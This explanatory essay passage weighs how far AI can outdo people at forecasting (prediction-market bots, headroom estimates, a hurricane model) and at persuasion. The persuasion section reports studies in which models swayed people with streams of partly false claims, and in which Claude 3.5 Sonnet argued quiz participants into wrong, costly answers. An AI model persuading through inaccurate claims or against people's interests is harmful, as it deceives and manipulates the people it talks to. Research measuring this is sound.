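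On this view, people often use judgement because they have no time for analysis. A team with enough time and translators could do the same research, so the bots' advantage is mostly that they learn more per hour. But a forecast that takes a month is no use for an election next week.

Speed also explains some of the large profits that AI companies report. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the founder of one company says its AI turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. A person might need hours to find one badly priced bet, while a bot can search hundreds of markets a week. The founder did not expect to repeat the result, because the AI had already made most of the easy profits. A bot could make this much without forecasting any single event better than the best human forecasters.

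### How much better a forecast could be

Daniel Reeves, a computer scientist, expects AI to level off near the best human forecasters. Part of the case comes from *Prediction Without Markets*, a 2010 study by Goel, Reeves and colleagues. It covered thousands of sporting events and films and found that prediction markets did only slightly better than polls and simple statistical models. In American professional football, according to Messy Matters' *Prediction Without Markets*, the Las Vegas betting market predicted final scores only 3% more accurately than a model with three parameters, and 1% more accurately than a poll of fans.

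Reeves suggests that a few obvious facts account for nearly everything anyone can predict, and that the rest is chance. Thousands of gamblers with money at stake could hardly predict better than a one-line model.

In the Astral Codex Ten post that used chess handicaps, Alexander replies that 3% is not as small as it sounds. The simplest football model is based only on which team is playing at home. Adding both teams' win-loss records improved its predictions only twice as much as then switching to the market did. Sports leagues also try to make games unpredictable, for example by capping what teams can spend on players.

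Goel's team had anticipated the second point and looked separately at games between a winning team and a losing one, where the result should be easier to predict. The market's typical error in those games was still 13.0 to 13.2 points, compared with 13.5 for the model that used the teams' records.

Alexander adds that geopolitics is more predictable than sport. Metaculus professionals beat constant guesses of 50% by 0.13 Brier points, while the sports markets beat such guesses by only 0.04, so the sports results do not set a limit for geopolitical forecasting. But the difference may only mean that the geopolitical questions are easier, and it doesn't show how much better than the professionals a forecaster could do.

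To estimate that room, Alexander uses a scale on which an average person scores 0, a professional forecaster 35, the elite team Samotsvety up to 50 and a perfect forecaster 100. He then supposes that the best possible AI would beat top people by as much as some earlier advance beat what came before it. For each such advance, he estimates the average probability the AI would give to events that a market puts at 50% and that do happen.

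| Size of the advance | Best possible score | Average forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction markets over simple models | 56 | 54% |
| Samotsvety over other professionals | 65 | 56% |
| Three pawns in chess | 85 | 62% |

These are gains of 4 to 12 percentage points over the market. They sound small partly because they are averages. Suppose half of the events the market puts at 50% really have a 64% chance and the rest have a 36% chance, and the AI can tell which are which. More of the 64% events will happen, so the AI's average forecast for the events that happen will be 0.64 × 0.64 + 0.36 × 0.36, or about 54%. A 4-point gain is therefore consistent with an AI that typically moves a forecast by 14 points, and a 12-point gain would require moves of about 25 points.

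The estimates are shaky. Samotsvety's score of 50 comes from a record the team published about itself, and one of Alexander's reviewers suggested that 40 would be more realistic. With that score, the team's lead over other professionals would shrink from 15 points to 5, and the second estimate of the ceiling would fall from 65 to 45. Alexander also treats three pawns as three times the gap between the world champion and an average grandmaster, but on Kaufman's figures they are closer to twice that gap.

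A deeper problem is that we can't infer the size of one advance from the size of another. Chess has no irreducible error, so the headroom above human players there is little evidence about elections. Alexander calls the arithmetic napkin maths and notes that he relied on AI for some of the inputs. His figures help show what different amounts of headroom would mean in practice, but they are poor evidence of how much there is. He puts the chance that AI will go far beyond the best people at about 70%.

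Repeated errors in the same direction are better evidence that forecasts could improve. Alexander reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. Early in the summer of 2026, they put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year at 5%, and OpenAI solved one in September. A single surprise proves little, since events with a 5% chance sometimes happen. But chance does not explain why forecasters keep underestimating progress, so somebody who understood the subject better could probably reduce the error.

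Researchers can measure irreducible error more directly in a simulated world. The Forecasting Research Institute is using *Freeciv*, a strategy game about building civilisations, to test forecasts of what would happen if one thing changed. Researchers can replay the same saved position many times and count how often each outcome follows. These counts let them estimate the true probability of each outcome, which they can't do this way for a real election because it happens only once.

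### An extra day of warning

Weather forecasters have an advantage over political ones because they can test their methods on thousands of similar events. AFP reported in November 2026 that three-day forecasts from Google DeepMind's hurricane model are on average as good as two-day forecasts from earlier models. The meteorologist Michael Lowry wrote in September that the model had predicted storms' paths that season better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, by up to 30% five days ahead. It had roughly matched the official forecasts of storms' strength.

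The official forecasts come from experts who can consult many computer models, so the comparison was with people and their tools. Forecasts well within the roughly ten-day limit on detailed forecasting could still be improved, even though the atmosphere is chaotic and experts had spent decades improving their forecasts with supercomputers.

The same may not be true of wars and elections. Storms obey the same physical laws every year, and instruments record them constantly. Google DeepMind said in 2025 that it had trained its cyclone model on records of nearly 5,000 storms over 45 years. Nobody has records of that many similar wars, and politicians can change their plans in response to a forecast. The cyclone case is good evidence that human short-term forecasts can be improved on even when the long term is unpredictable, but it doesn't show how much better political forecasts could be.

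### Changing people's minds

Persuasion is harder to test than forecasting, because researchers cannot try to talk people into doing themselves serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that many experiments test only whether people will agree, which requires no sacrifice. Others test whether people will donate a small bonus to charity, which many would do anyway.

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 Americans debate either a person or GPT-4 online, on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Some opponents received personal details about the participant, including age, education and political affiliation.

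When GPT-4 had these details, the odds that a participant would agree with it more after the debate were 81% higher than for a human opponent without them (95% confidence interval, 26% to 161%). Without the details, GPT-4's advantage was small enough to be due to chance. The details did not clearly help human opponents. This suggests that GPT-4 was better than people at fitting an argument to a particular person.

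A much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), points to a different explanation. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of people no model had tried to persuade.

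On average, the models moved opinions by about 9 points. The most persuasive setup moved them by about 16 points, and by 26 among people who initially disagreed. Over a third of the effect remained in follow-up surveys a month later.

Personal details added less than one point in this study. Extra training for persuasion increased the effect by up to 51%, and instructions about how to argue by up to 27%. The best instruction was to supply as many facts and as much evidence as possible. Instructions to appeal to the participant's moral values, or to draw out their own experiences first, worked worse than just telling the model to be persuasive.

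### Insight into people or volume of information

These results suggest that the models persuade more through the volume of information than through insight. The researchers assigned the instructions at random, so the advantage of the information-heavy instruction is unlikely to come from differences between participants. The number of checkable claims the models made also explained about 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between setups. The most persuasive setup made about 22 claims per conversation, or roughly one every half minute, which a person would struggle to look up and type.

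About 30% of those claims were inaccurate, and methods that made the models more persuasive generally made them less truthful. A listener doesn't have time to check 22 claims during a short conversation, and an honest person who checked each claim before making it would make far fewer.

The two studies' results may differ partly because of sample size. Salvi's team divided 900 people among 12 conditions, so they could easily have overestimated the effect of using personal details. Hackenburg's study could detect effects of less than a point, but it tested only certain ways of personalising an argument. A model that had interacted with somebody for years might personalise its arguments much better.

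Greater general ability seems to make models only modestly more persuasive. In an earlier experiment with nearly 26,000 Americans, Hackenburg and colleagues tested short political messages from 24 models of very different sizes. The largest models were only slightly more persuasive than models a tenth of their size, and most of the difference came from whether a model wrote a coherent message on the right topic. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that persuasion has a low ceiling. However, extra training later produced much larger gains than size did, so the plateau applied to increasing model size rather than to persuasion in general.

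Another experiment came closer to testing whether AI can persuade people against their own interests. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025), Philipp Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues paid participants for correct answers in a quiz while either a person or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to influence them. The human persuaders earned a bonus for succeeding. When arguing for wrong answers, Claude reduced participants' accuracy by about 15 percentage points, compared with about 8 for the human persuaders.

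Participants who believed Claude therefore lost money, and Claude was nearly twice as effective as the human persuaders at causing these losses. This is evidence against the prediction but does not yet refute it. The sums were small, and participants thought they were choosing the answer that would pay. Persuading people to do what they know will harm them may be much harder. The human persuaders were also ordinary participants, while Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison is with trained people, such as professional negotiators or fraudsters.

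Researchers could test whether a model's advantage in persuasion comes from insight or volume by giving trained human persuaders the same facts as the model, already written out, and limiting the model to a person's reply speed. If the advantage disappeared, it would have come from finding and delivering information quickly. If it remained, the model would be better at choosing what to tell a particular person.
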